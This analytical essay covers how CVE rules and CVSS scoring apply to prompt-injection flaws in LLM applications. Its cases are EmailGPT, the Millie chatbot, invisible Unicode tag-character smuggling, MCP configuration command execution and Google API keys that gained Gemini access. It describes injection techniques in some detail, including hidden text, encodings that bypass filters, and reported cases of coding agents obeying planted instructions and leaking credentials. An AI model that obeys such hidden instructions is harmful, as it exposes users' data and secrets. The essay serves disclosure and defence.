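4. No CNA had refused the request, so neither a Root nor the CNA of last resort needed to be involved.

The record describes EmailGPT as a service but has no hosted-service tag. That may be correct, because Black Duck links to a public code repository and the product included a browser extension, so people could run at least part of it themselves. The record lists all versions up to a certain commit (a saved state of the code) as affected. The commit identifies the exact code but not the GPT model that answered the researcher's requests, so someone who installed the same code today might get different results.

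#### Would it qualify today?

It is less clear under the rules whether EmailGPT had a vulnerability. The record describes the system prompts as "hard-coded". If they were in the public repository, anyone could already read them, and making the model print them would reveal nothing secret. The other effects listed in the record, unrelated answers and harmful information, have no clear security impact either.

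Black Duck's third concern is stronger. The developers paid OpenAI for every request, so an attacker could run up a large bill by sending enough of them. A CNA may treat the lack of a usage limit as a vulnerability, but the EmailGPT record describes the flaw as an injection and does not mention missing limits.

A CNA would probably still assign an ID. In November 2026, the security company VulnCheck published CVE-2026-126767 for REMS, a monitoring product with a chat assistant. The record, reproduced in CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, describes only the disclosure of a hidden system prompt, which could help an attacker write further injections. The case for giving EmailGPT an ID is at least as strong. But one CNA's decision does not bind the others, and a CNA could reasonably reject EmailGPT for lack of security impact.

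### Millie, a chatbot with two flaws

In March 2026, INCIBE published CVE-2026-4399 for a direct prompt injection that got around the restrictions on Millie, a chatbot made by the Spanish company 1millionbot. The attacker phrased a question so that, when the model answered "true", it also carried out a hidden instruction. The attacker could then use Millie for unrelated tasks at the expense of 1millionbot, which paid for access to OpenAI's models. The case resembles EmailGPT's, except that the developer fixed the flaw.

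The CVE Program's *Multiple vulnerabilities in 1millionbot Millie chatbot* (2026), the CVE Record, gives contradictory version information. It lists 3.6.0 as the affected version and marks all others as unaffected by default, but according to its solution text, 1millionbot fixed the flaw in 3.6.0. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in 1millionbot Millie chatbot* (2026), the assigner's advisory, lists versions before 3.6.0 as affected, which is much more plausible. A scanner that read only the record's version fields would flag the fixed version and report the vulnerable ones as unaffected.

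The record also lacks the hosted-service tag. The advisory's second flaw, CVE-2026-4400, is at a web address on 1millionbot's own server, so at least part of Millie is hosted. Whether the tag applies depends on whether customers can also run the product themselves.

The second flaw, a conventional one, let anyone with the ID of another user's conversation read it without logging in. INCIBE gave this flaw a severity of 7.0 and the prompt injection 8.7, although exposing private conversations would seem worse to most people than letting a stranger use a chatbot for unrelated tasks. The conversation flaw scored lower partly because INCIBE considered the attack difficult, presumably because the attacker first needed a valid ID. INCIBE also recorded the harm as affecting other systems and not Millie itself, which is strange because the exposed chats were Millie's own.

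### The weakness label CWE-1427

The CWE catalogue's entry for prompt injection is CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". It applies when a product builds prompts from outside data in a way that the model fails to distinguish users' input from the developer's instructions. Praetorian, a security company, submitted the entry on 21 June 2024. The EmailGPT record had appeared about two weeks earlier, so Synopsys had used CWE-74, a much broader label for injection of any kind.

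According to MITRE's *CWE-1427*, CNAs may use the label for real vulnerabilities, and it is specific enough to suggest ways of detecting and preventing the flaw. But the entry's notes, which CIRCL also reproduces, limit it to mistakes in how the product constructs the prompt. A different label may fit better if the root cause is:

- sensitive information that the developer put in the prompt by accident
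- content from a third party that the product should not have trusted, as may happen in indirect prompt injection
- a jailbreak

These notes make the invoice leak hard to label. The customer's message did enter the prompt, but the main flaw was arguably that the assistant trusted the message, or that it sent mail based on the model's output. MITRE's neighbouring entry CWE-1426 addresses the second of these, since it covers products that do not adequately check what a generative model produces. Another candidate is CWE-349, for accepting untrusted data along with trusted data. A CNA doesn't have to choose one, because a record can list several types. The CNA VulDB, for example, used both CWE-1427 and CWE-349 for a flaw in DeepSeek-Reasonix, a coding tool.

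CNAs often use CWE-1427 for indirect injection anyway. VulnCheck applied it to Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha, two products that ran system commands after reading instructions on web pages. Both lacked an approval step, so CWE-1426 would arguably have been more informative for a developer trying to prevent the same mistake.

The CWE-1427 label is also a poor basis for counting. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, links 29 vulnerabilities to it. One is a flaw in a Johnson Controls installer that lets an attacker exploit the order in which a program looks for its files. The record mentions language models only in the name of the weakness, so the label looks like a mistake. The label is also sometimes missing where it belongs. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) classified Millie's injection as CWE-77, ordinary command injection, so a search for CWE-1427 could miss it. INCIBE's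 *CVE-2026-4399* (2026) also displays CWE-77, although its advisory used CWE-1427.

### How EmailGPT scored both 6.5 and 9.1

A CVSS score comes from a short list of choices called a vector. Synopsys's vector for EmailGPT under CVSS 3.1 consists of eight choices, and the first four describe how hard the attack is:

- The attack vector (AV) is "adjacent", meaning that the attacker must be on the same local network or similarly close.
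- The attack complexity (AC) is low.
- The attacker needs no privileges (PR), such as an account.
- No other user has to do anything (UI).

The scope (S) is "unchanged", meaning the damage stays within the same security boundary. Harm to confidentiality (C) is rated high, and harm to integrity (I) and availability (A) is rated none.

Each choice has a fixed numerical weight. When the scope is unchanged, the formulas are:

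- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

High harm has a weight of 0.56 and no harm has a weight of 0, so EmailGPT's impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60. Its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 2.84. The sum is 6.43. CVSS always rounds up to the next tenth, so the final score is 6.5, which is medium.

NVD analysed the flaw separately on 18 June 2024. Its vector, preserved in the change history of *CVE-2024-5184* (2024), differs in two places.

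| | Synopsys | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Adjacent (0.62) | Network (0.85) |
| Harm to availability | None (0) | High (0.56) |
| Exploitability | 2.84 | 3.89 |
| Impact | 3.60 | 5.18 |
| Score | 6.5 | 9.1 |

CERT.hr's *CVE-2024-5184* shows the same two components for the higher score, rounded to 3.9 and 5.2. The disagreement about availability affected the score more than the one about the attack vector. Changing only availability would have raised Synopsys's score to 8.1, while changing only the attack vector would have raised it to 7.5.

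NVD was probably right about the attack vector. EmailGPT was an online service, and Synopsys itself wrote that anyone with access to the service could exploit the flaw. Nothing suggests that the attacker had to be on the victim's local network.

Availability is more debatable. Black Duck's advisory lists denial of service among the effects, but the vector records no harm to availability. If the developers had a spending limit with OpenAI, an attacker could have used it up and stopped the service for everyone. If there was no limit, the service would have kept running and the developers would have received a larger bill. CVSS has no separate category for money, so the score for this risk depends on a billing setting that outsiders can't see.

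Both sides also rated the harm to confidentiality as high, which is hard to justify for an ordinary system prompt. VulnCheck rated it as low for the leak in REMS and gave that flaw a score of 4.3. EmailGPT would score 5.3 if it were rated as a network attack with low harm to confidentiality and none to availability.

Synopsys's record also contains a CVSS 4.0 score of 8.5. In the 4.0 vector the attacker needs low privileges, but in the 3.1 vector none. The 4.0 vector also includes serious harm to other systems, although the 3.1 vector lists the scope as unchanged. So part of the gap between 6.5 and 8.5 comes from different judgements about the same flaw, not from the newer version of CVSS.

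The displayed severity score can change without a new analysis. cve-old.yack.one's *CVE-2024-5184* (2024) shows the score dropping from 9.1 to 6.5 on 21 November 2024, but the change history for that day lists only an added reference. The site may have switched from NVD's score to Synopsys's. NVD's *CVE-2024-5184 Detail* (2024) lists the entry as awaiting reanalysis.

A similar disagreement about Millie does not show in the score. INCIBE recorded high harm to confidentiality and none to integrity. NVD's CVSS 3.1 vector, in the change history of *CVE-2026-4399* (2026), reverses these ratings. The 3.1 formula gives both kinds of harm the same weight, so either choice produces 7.5. People who compare vulnerabilities should read the vectors as well as the scores.

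### Attacks that work only sometimes

CVSS has no metric for an attack's success rate. The closest one in version 3.1 is attack complexity, which is low if the attacker can expect repeatable success and high if success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control.

For example, a reasonable vector for the invoice leak describes a network attack that needs no privileges, requires the user to ask for a summary, and seriously harms confidentiality. It scores 6.5 with low attack complexity and 5.3 with high. Whether an injection works nine times in ten or once in a hundred, it has to get one of those two scores. CVSS 4.0 adds a metric for attack requirements, which can reflect that an attacker may have to try several times, but that metric also has only two values.

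How the success rate affects attack complexity also depends on how easily the attacker can retry. A user who injects text directly can keep trying. At three successes in ten, ten independent tries have about a 97 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7¹⁰), so low complexity is a fair choice. In an indirect attack, each try may need the victim to open another message, and a failed attempt may alert them, so the same rate could justify high complexity.

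CNAs do not seem to have settled on how to rate attack complexity when an attack relies on a model obeying planted text. VulnCheck rated it low for Vibe-Trading, which ran commands planted on web pages, and high for a tool from the maker of the task manager Vikunja, which took instructions from project titles. Neither record gives a success rate or explains the complexity rating. The difference may be justified, since the Vikunja attacker needs write access to a project and has to wait for a coding session to load it. Under CVSS 3.1, the high rating lowers the Vikunja tool's score from 4.6 to 3.7.

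CNAs could reduce such inconsistencies by stating the number of tries and successes in the description. Researchers should also be careful about asking a language model for the score. At a CVE Program forum in July 2026, Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA reported that models can inflate severity when asked directly for a number and may do better when they judge each CVSS metric against defined criteria.

#### Other ways to rate severity

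Microsoft's severity table for AI flaws uses categories such as "critical" and "important" instead of a numerical formula. The rating for prompt injection depends on what the attacker gains and whether the victim has to do anything. An attack that takes another user's data without any action by that user ranks above one that needs a click. The table is easier to apply to the invoice leak than CVSS, but neither measures how often an attack works.

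OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is for AI agents, which are systems that can take actions with tools. It starts from a CVSS score and factors in traits such as how independently the agent acts, which tools it can use and how unpredictable its behaviour is. Tools and independence are useful additions because they largely determine how much harm an injection can do.

In AIVSS, unpredictability increases the risk because an unpredictable agent is harder to control, while in CVSS an unreliable attack can lower the score. Both can be reasonable, since the first concerns the product and the second a particular attack. Anyone who combines them should check that the same randomness hasn't both raised and lowered the result. None of the three systems reports how often an injection worked under stated conditions, which is the number readers would most want.

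CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, adds labels to CVE Records instead of a single number. They show whether exploitation is known, whether attackers could automate it and how much control it gives them. EmailGPT and Millie are both labelled as having no known exploitation and a partial technical impact. CISA judged that attackers could automate the attack on Millie but not the one on EmailGPT. It gives no reason in the records, and the difference is hard to explain because the two injections are so similar.

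### The load on CNAs of last resort

For a wrapper outside every other CNA's scope, meeting the 72-hour deadlines depends on very busy organisations. Reports of flaws found with AI tools have increased the work throughout the system. By early August 2026, GitHub had published more than 7,000 CVE IDs that year, which one of its managers believed was an annual record for any CNA. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA's response team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time.

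At the July forum, CISA's Daniel Larson described how this affects CNAs of last resort. They may have to decide from incomplete technical information, and they depend on suppliers who are often too overloaded to check it. AI tools also find flaws in abandoned projects and in components that nobody is clearly responsible for. A small wrapper whose developer has moved on would be an example.

Under the rules, CNAs of last resort may skip notifying suppliers that are not CNAs and don't have to publish their own advisories. A wrapper developer could therefore first learn of a flaw from a published CVE Record. Researchers can help by sending the CNA a short, complete report and a list of their attempts to reach the developer.

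### Labs that assign IDs for other companies' products

In 2026, the CVE Program began a pilot that lets leading AI companies assign IDs to vulnerabilities their models discover in other suppliers' software. OpenAI and Anthropic received temporary CNA status. The pilot runs for six months, after which the Program will review it and may change, extend or end it.

These models will probably find mostly conventional flaws in code, but the terms don't exclude wrappers. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires reproducible evidence and a human check of each finding. The labs must also offer a fix or mitigation where feasible, unless the supplier has said it doesn't want one.

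How much say a wrapper developer has depends on its relationship with the CVE Program:

- If the developer is a CNA, or the Program's list names it under another CNA, the lab must not assign the ID.
- If the developer's security policy names a CNA, the lab has to work with that CNA, unless restrictive terms make this impossible.
- In other cases, the lab must tell the developer that it can choose a CNA. If no other CNA has assigned and published an ID after 72 hours, the lab can do so.

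The third group probably contains most wrapper developers, and 72 hours gives a small company little time to respond. A report sent on Friday evening could lead to a public record on Monday evening. If the same terms had applied to EmailGPT, and the first message had explained the choice of CNA, Synopsys could have published on 29 February 2024 instead of 5 June.

The pilot does not make 72 hours the standard disclosure deadline. Participants also need a documented disclosure process for medium- and high-severity flaws, must notify suppliers before going public and should minimise the time that users are exposed to an unfixed flaw. A lab that published details of a working attack after three days, with no fix available, would struggle to claim that it had minimised this exposure. But the document doesn't say how long a lab should wait beyond the 72 hours, so developers depend on each lab's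 policy.

Hosted wrappers fit the pilot less well because participants have to identify a product by its repository or download and should give ranges of released versions where possible. A service that runs only on its developer's server may have neither a repository nor a version number. The pilot also focuses on products in significant use, although its suggested priorities include suppliers who don't respond and products without a supplier CNA.

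A lab that finds a flaw in a wrapper built on its own model may have a conflict of interest, because it would be both the model provider and the organisation that names the affected product in the public record. Its terms require it to coordinate with its Root if the scope is disputed, but do not require it to step aside. The wrapper's developer could ask another CNA to handle the case, provided it acts within the 72 hours.

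A developer can prepare for this without becoming a CNA. It can publish a security policy that names a CNA whose scope covers the product, and make sure someone reads the security mailbox at weekends.

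## Whether the fault lies with the model provider or the application developer

The CVE Record for the invoice leak would probably name the email assistant as the affected product. Its developer might object that its code worked as written and that it can't change the model. Fault can mean that a company should have prevented the leak, or only that it can now most easily prevent the next one. These may be different companies. If a provider changes a default and exposes a thousand products, the provider is to blame, but each developer may be able to fix its own product sooner.

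### The case for developer fault

The argument has four premises:

1. Language models can't reliably separate instructions from data.
2. Developers have had public warning of this.
3. The developer chooses what the model reads and what it can do.
4. A company that connects a component with a known limitation to something valuable is responsible for containing the damage.

If all four are true, the email assistant's developer is at fault for the invoice leak. NVIDIA uses similar reasoning to argue for attaching CVE IDs to applications.

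The first premise has good support. David C derives it from the way models process text, and tests on products also support it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, none of the agents attacked reliably distinguished legitimate content from injected instructions. In one test, a researcher, Guan, put instructions in the title of a proposed code change. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which scans such changes for vulnerabilities, followed the instructions and included leaked credentials in its output, which then appeared as a comment on the change.

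However, "not reliably" leaves room for differences between models. A provider can't remove prompt injection altogether, but it may be able to remove one form of it, as OpenAI did with the invisible characters described below. The developer has to deal with whatever no provider can fix, but it is less clear that the developer should also be responsible for what its own provider could have fixed and didn't.

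The warnings in the second premise do exist. For example, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosts models for other companies' applications, published *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, which includes code that developers can copy and advises them to keep other injection defences. A developer could reply that such warnings are scattered across blog posts and that some official advice has turned out to be wrong, as when Google told developers for years that certain API keys were not secrets. This reply excuses a developer who followed the provider's instructions, but it is a weak excuse for one who connected a mail tool to a model without ever reading about prompt injection.

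The third premise matters most in the invoice leak, because the developer decided that the assistant could send mail without approval. The developer may also be the only company that can tell when text is hidden. In *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, Schneier describes an attack in which the researcher Bargury hid a 300-word prompt in a shared document in white, size-one type. The letters themselves are ordinary, so if the application sends only the words, the provider receives no colour or type size and cannot know that a person would have missed them.

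An email assistant has to read mail from strangers, so a developer might argue that it had little real choice, but it could still have restricted sending. The assistant could ask for approval before it sends anything, or send only to people the user has written to before. Either restriction would make the product somewhat less convenient but still useful.

The fourth premise is harder to defend in its general form. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft know their own models better than any customer, yet Guan's attacks worked on their agents too. If the companies with the most expertise can't build an agent that resists injection, it seems harsh to blame a three-person firm for the same failure. But the firm can still be at fault for leaving out a specific safeguard, such as an approval step that would have stopped the invoices. A developer should be held responsible for omitting safeguards that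 were known and affordable, but not for every successful injection.

### The case for provider fault

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. Only the provider can change the model and its API.
2. The provider's defaults, libraries and examples shape the applications that developers build.
3. One upstream fix, meaning a fix in the component that others build on, protects thousands of applications at once.
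4. The company that can prevent a harm most cheaply should do so.

The first premise, that only the provider can change the model, is true of any model that runs only on the provider's servers. But the developer can often filter the model's inputs or check its outputs, so the provider's exclusive control matters only when these measures don't work or the developer can't know they are needed.

A model provider can be responsible for an insecure default even though developers can change it. Under the CVE Program's rule 4.1.3, CNAs should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, especially if the settings allow direct exploitation or produce surprising, poorly documented behaviour. CNAs may make an exception for defaults that are widely known and consistently well documented. A provider can therefore shift some responsibility for an unsafe default to developers by documenting it clearly.

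The third premise is mostly about numbers. If 1,000 wrappers share a flaw and 90 percent of their developers fix it within a year, 100 wrappers are still exposed, and their users probably don't know it. A single change to the API would have protected all 1,000 on the same day.

A provider's fixes can also break applications, because the provider doesn't know what each one is for. A filter that removes invisible characters would suit the email assistant but would ruin a security tool that uses the same model to inspect suspicious text. The usual answer is to make the safe behaviour the default and let developers turn it off. A developer who turns it off has made a deliberate choice and can fairly be held responsible for the consequences.

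The provider also can't always fix a problem more easily than the developer. A provider can easily strip a range of characters for everyone, but it would struggle to decide which of a stranger's emails justify sending an invoice, so the developer's approval screen is the easier remedy. Both companies can be at fault for one incident, for example if the provider chose an unsafe default and the developer ignored a clear warning about it.

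### What the CVE rules settle

The CVE rules determine who assigns IDs and how many a flaw gets, but not who is to blame. In practice, the number of IDs affects which products the public records name. Much depends on whether flaws are independently fixable, meaning that one can be fixed without the other.

Rule 4.2.13 covers several products with the same flaw. If they are vulnerable because they share the vulnerable code, the CNA must assign only one ID for all of them. For example, two email assistants might both leak data because of a mistake in the open-source library they use to display images. If the two developers had each made the same mistake in their own code, each product should get its own ID. The same applies if the CNA can't tell whether the products share the code.

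Two applications that call the same hosted model don't contain a copy of it, so rule 4.2.14 usually fits them better. Under that rule, each insecure application gets its own ID if there is a secure way to use the model's functionality, and they all share a single ID if there is none. If the CNA is uncertain, it should assign a separate ID to each known vulnerable application.

A CNA gives each affected application its own CVE ID even when it is unsure whether the model can be used securely, so a list of these IDs isn't evidence that anyone found the developers at fault.

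The rule doesn't define "a secure way." A useful reading is that developers must be able to use the function for its intended purpose and to find out how to do so safely. For the email assistant, an approval step meets both conditions. This reading is more useful than a broader one that includes disconnecting the model from every tool, because then there would almost always be a secure way and a shared ID would almost never be appropriate.

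The invoice leak happened because the model followed instructions in hidden text and the tool sent mail without approval. Removing either condition would have stopped the leak, but CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should treat interdependent conditions as one vulnerability. The leak will therefore have one CVE record rather than separate records for the provider and the developer, even if both companies later make changes.

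Under Rule 4.2.16.6, a developer that is a CNA must defer to an upstream supplier that is also a CNA, so a model provider with that status decides first whether its own model is vulnerable. A denial from the provider would not bind other CNAs. If the provider assigns an ID, a developer that updates to the repaired component doesn't get another one, and its advisory should cite the provider's ID.

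### Two tests for locating a flaw

Two comparisons can help a researcher work out where a flaw comes from, though they are not part of the CVE rules. The first is to try the attack in the same application with a different model. The second is to try it in another application that uses the same model, reads similar content and has similar tools.

| Works with another model? | Works in another application? | Likely source of the flaw |
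|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A limitation that many models share, or another component that both applications use |
| Yes | No | The application |
| No | Yes | The model or its API |
| No | No | The combination of this model and this application |

If the invoice attack works on the email assistant with three different models but fails in a rival assistant that asks the user before sending, the flaw is probably in the application. If the attack works in both assistants but fails when either switches to another provider's model, the original model's provider should investigate. In the last row, the developer can usually act sooner because it can change either the system prompt or the model.

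The results are often a matter of degree. A run of failed attempts on a second model doesn't show that the model resists the attack, just as a run of failures after a vendor's fix doesn't show that the fix works. Researchers should compare the success rates on the two models and make enough attempts to distinguish them.

The choice of the second application also affects the answer. A researcher who builds a bare test program with a mail tool and no approval step will find that the attack works there too, and may wrongly conclude that the original application is not to blame. Using an existing product and stating which safeguards it has makes the comparison fairer.

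Outsiders can run the first test on products that let users choose a model, as many code editors do, or on open-source wrappers that they run themselves. For other products, only the developer can run it, because only the developer can change the model. Neither test shows what a company owed its users. A developer that knows its chosen model follows instructions in invisible text may still have a duty to remove that text, even though the table would attribute the fault to the model.

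### Invisible text that models read

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes a block of 128 "tag" characters that mirror ordinary English letters and punctuation. Most programs don't display them. They have a small legitimate use in some flag emojis. For example, the emoji for the flag of England consists of a black flag, five tag letters and a tag that marks the end.

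Riley Goodside discovered in January 2024 that ChatGPT could read instructions in these characters. In his example, hidden text made it create an image that the visible text had not requested. The security blog Embrace The Red then published *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, which converts text to and from the invisible form. Its author, Johann, suggested that the models' training data had contained such characters. He also noted that models can write them, so an answer could carry private data that the user doesn't see. He advised developers to filter the characters from the input and the output.

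#### How the providers responded

OpenAI removed the characters before they could affect its models. In 2025, Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* reported that all the major vendors had known about the problem, most of them for more than 16 months, and that only OpenAI seemed to have fixed it in the model or API. An earlier post on the same blog credited "a few vendors" with API fixes, so the number of vendors that fixed it is uncertain.

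As far as the blog's author knew, Anthropic had no plans to fix the behaviour in its models, and he took this to mean that application developers were responsible for it. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* reports that when he later repeated an attack, on 10 February 2026, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code consistently detected the characters and refused. He could not tell whether this change was deliberate. The claude.ai website had no such protection for Skills, instruction files that extend what an agent can do.

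Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* says that Google had not fixed this vulnerability in its models or API more than a year after first receiving a report. The flaw therefore affected applications built on Gemini, including Google's own coding agent Jules.

In September 2025, Viktor Markopoulos of the security company FireTail reported a similar attack on Gemini in Google Workspace. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by vict0ni, describes calendar invitations that displayed the title "Meeting." while Gemini also read out the hidden words "It is optional." Hidden text could also replace the organiser's name and the meeting link. The victim didn't have to accept the invitation.

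Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini* reports that Google declined to fix the ASCII smuggling flaw and called it social engineering, an attack that works by deceiving a person. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) describes this decision as leaving responsibility with the end user, which would mean that neither the provider nor the developer is at fault.

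Google's position is defensible for the calendar demonstration, because the user still has to act on the false details, for instance by opening the link. But a user can hardly be blamed for missing characters that the screen doesn't show. The argument also doesn't apply to applications with more powerful tools. Hidden text could make Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, find a secret API key on the user's computer and send it out in a web address, without anyone having to believe a false statement.

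#### How application developers responded

Sourcegraph took responsibility for fixing the flaw in Amp. It received a report on 14 June 2025 and quickly fixed the problem, apparently by removing the invisible characters from the input. Amazon also took responsibility for the flaw in Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that uses Anthropic's Claude models. According to Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*, the company received the report on 5 July 2025 and called the problem resolved by 8 August. AWS said it would issue neither a CVE ID nor an advisory. The researcher had trouble finding where to send the report, because Amazon's programme on HackerOne did not yet cover its AI products.

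The filter is short but easy to get wrong. Java stores a tag character as two halves. If an attacker places one such pair inside another, a filter that runs once removes the inner pair, and the outer halves join to form a new tag character. AWS therefore repeats the removal until nothing changes. As a minor side effect, the affected flag emojis appear as plain black flags.

#### Applying the tests and the rules

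In this case, the two tests point to the model or its API. Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf* found that the code editor Windsurf was susceptible to hidden instructions with Claude but not with another model, SWE-1. Claude also followed hidden instructions in other applications, including Amazon Q and GitHub Copilot.

FireTail's results seem to conflict with this. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok were susceptible in FireTail's tests, but ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted. FireTail tested finished chatbots, so its results can't show whether a model or the code around it stopped the attack. A filter in Claude's chatbot could explain the difference. The attack is also unreliable. Claude models sometimes refuse hidden instructions, and Embrace The Red found that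 putting a short visible phrase before them made the attack work more often.

Under rule 4.2.14, however, the IDs would go to the applications. Developers can use the models securely by stripping the characters, so each application that fails to do so should get its own ID. Unlike the tests, which identify what causes the behaviour, the rule depends on whether the developer could have avoided the harm.

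The model provider and the application developer share the fault here, but the provider's share is larger than it is for prompt injection in general. The characters have almost no legitimate use in prompts, and OpenAI showed that a provider could remove them. Developers have had less excuse each year since 2024 for not knowing about the problem.

A provider's filter would not end the problem, because attackers can hide text in other ways. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* shows how to encode any text with just two invisible characters, one for 0 and one for 1. Another method hides data in variation selectors, characters that normally control how an emoji looks. FireTail's *Peek a Boo 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026) found that Gemini and Grok were susceptible to this method and four other systems were not. Removing tag characters would still take away the easiest method, because many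 models read them directly, whereas these other encodings often need extra instructions or a tool to decode them.

Web formatting can also hide text. The security company LayerX used a custom font and page styling to show people different words from the ones an AI assistant would read in the page's code. Every vendor it contacted except Microsoft considered this out of scope. A model that receives only the page's code can't see what the browser displays, so the fix probably belongs in the application that fetches the page.

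Providers do fix hidden-text flaws in their own applications. Anthropic repaired one in claude.ai that let a web link open a new chat with invisible instructions already in the prompt, according to Oasis Security's *Claudy Day*. Google removes suspicious web addresses from answers in its Gemini app. But a third-party application that calls the same model doesn't necessarily get these protections, since they may be part of the provider's application and not the model.

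### The Model Context Protocol and local programs

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic created and maintains it. The program that supplies the tools is called an MCP server, and it can run on the same machine as the application. In that case, the application starts it as follows:

1. A configuration entry gives the command that starts the server, such as a calendar program.
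2. The application passes the command to an MCP software development kit (SDK), a library that handles the protocol.
3. The SDK runs the command with the application's rights.
4. The application and the server exchange messages through standard input and output (STDIO), a basic channel between programs.

If an outsider can write the configuration entry, their command runs in step 3. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls this a systemic vulnerability in Anthropic's SDKs for Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust. The company's researchers ran commands on six live platforms. Nine of 11 MCP registries, which are directories of servers to install, also accepted the researchers' harmless test server.

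OX's figures of 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances are best read as upper limits. The download count includes repeat installations and applications where only the owner can write the configuration.

#### What OX and Anthropic each argued

OX repeatedly asked Anthropic to change the SDKs. According to OX, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was "expected" and by design, that the STDIO model was a secure default, and that developers were responsible for sanitising input. Anthropic did not object when OX said it would publish.

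Anthropic's reply has a sound basis. A function for starting programs has to run the command it receives. Operating systems have had such functions for decades, and when a website passes a visitor's text to one, engineers blame the website.

OX bases its case on how many developers made the same mistake. Its more than 30 separate disclosures suggest that the interface is easy to misuse. OX proposed that the SDKs run only commands on an approved list, or only servers declared in a manifest, a file that lists in advance what may run. Applications built on the SDKs would get either change as they updated.

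One of OX's own findings shows the limits of a list of approved commands. The product Upsonic already had such a list, but attackers could bypass it through the arguments of npx and npm, which download and run JavaScript packages. Many legitimate MCP servers start through npx, so a list in the SDK would have to allow npx to avoid breaking them, and would also need to control the arguments. A manifest might work better if outsiders can't edit it.

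#### The IDs for downstream products

OX lists CVE entries for ten products. It marks three as patched (LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT), six as reported, and Upsonic as "Warning". Tom's Hardware lists DocsGPT as only reported. OX gives Bisheng and Jaaz the same ID, CVE-2026-33224, so its list contains nine different IDs. Two products can share an ID if they share vulnerable code, but OX doesn't say that these do, and the repetition may be a mistake.

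Separate IDs for the products fit rule 4.2.14, because there is a secure way to start local servers. OX itself tells developers to keep user input out of the configuration, or to let users choose only from preset trusted commands. A single ID under rule 4.2.13 would require the shared SDK code to be vulnerable, which Anthropic denied. The rule on insecure defaults doesn't help OX much either, because the applications, not the SDK, expose the configuration to strangers.

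The two tests need some adjustment because the disputed component is a library, not a model. Most of the attacks OX lists go through a web interface or a settings file, so changing the model would make no difference. It is more useful to compare applications that use the same protocol. OX considers the coding tools Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Windsurf all vulnerable, but only Windsurf could be exploited without any user action. The application's design evidently affected how easy the attack was.

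On this evidence, the developers are mainly at fault for the listed flaws, though Anthropic could have made the mistake harder to make. Anthropic was also involved here as the developer of MCP rather than as a model provider. Only applications that use MCP can have the flaw, whether they are built on Claude or on a model from Google or OpenAI.

### Google API keys that gained access to Gemini

The dispute over Google's API keys also involves no model behaviour, but here the provider changed what an existing credential could do. Google uses one format of API key for several services. A key for Google Maps identifies the customer for billing, and Google's documentation tells developers to paste it into the code of their web pages, where anyone can read it. Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, explains how such a key becomes dangerous:

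1. A developer creates a Maps key and publishes it in a web page, as instructed.
2. Months or years later, a colleague turns on the Gemini API for the same Google Cloud project, perhaps to try out an idea.
3. The old key can now also use Gemini, and nobody receives a warning.
4. A visitor copies the key from the page and uses it to read files the company has uploaded to Gemini, or to run up its bill.

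Leon works for Truffle Security, a company that looks for leaked credentials. Its researchers searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 working keys with this problem. The owners included banks, security companies and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed, and the researchers could use it to list the available models. The 2,863 figure counts keys that gave access to Gemini, but doesn't show how many projects had private files there or how many attackers had used the keys.

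#### Who should have prevented it

Google could point out that the customer turned on the Gemini API and could have restricted the old key to Maps. Its console also warns about unauthorised use when someone creates an unrestricted key. Under the CVE rules, CNAs should not treat well-documented changes by an authorised user as vulnerabilities. Google would therefore have a good defence if its documentation had explained the consequence of turning on the API.

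According to Leon, it had not. Google stated in its security checklist for Firebase, its app-building platform, that API keys were not secrets. New keys were also unrestricted by default, so they worked with every service enabled in the project. This case closely fits the rule on surprising, poorly documented defaults. Willison (2026) also noted that it was easy to accidentally enable Gemini billing on an old public key.

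Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025, and four days later Google decided that the behaviour was intended. After the researchers sent examples from Google's own websites, Google changed the report's label from "Customer Issue" to "Bug" on 2 December, in effect moving the fault from its customers to itself. In January, it classified the flaw as a form of privilege escalation, in which someone gains more access than they should have.

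Google also began blocking the exposed keys from accessing Gemini and planned to make new keys from AI Studio, its site for Gemini developers, work only with Gemini. On 2 February 2026, it was still working on the root cause. The 90-day disclosure period ended on 19 February, and Leon had not seen a finished fix when he published.

#### How the rules and tests apply

Rule 4.2.14 gives an odd result if read literally. Customers had a secure way to use Google's keys, since they could restrict each key or keep Gemini in a separate project. Each affected website could therefore count as a vulnerable implementation, and CNAs might have to issue thousands of IDs to companies that had followed Google's instructions. This is a good reason to read the rule as also requiring that developers can find out about the secure way. Under that reading, the key system has one vulnerability, which is Google's.

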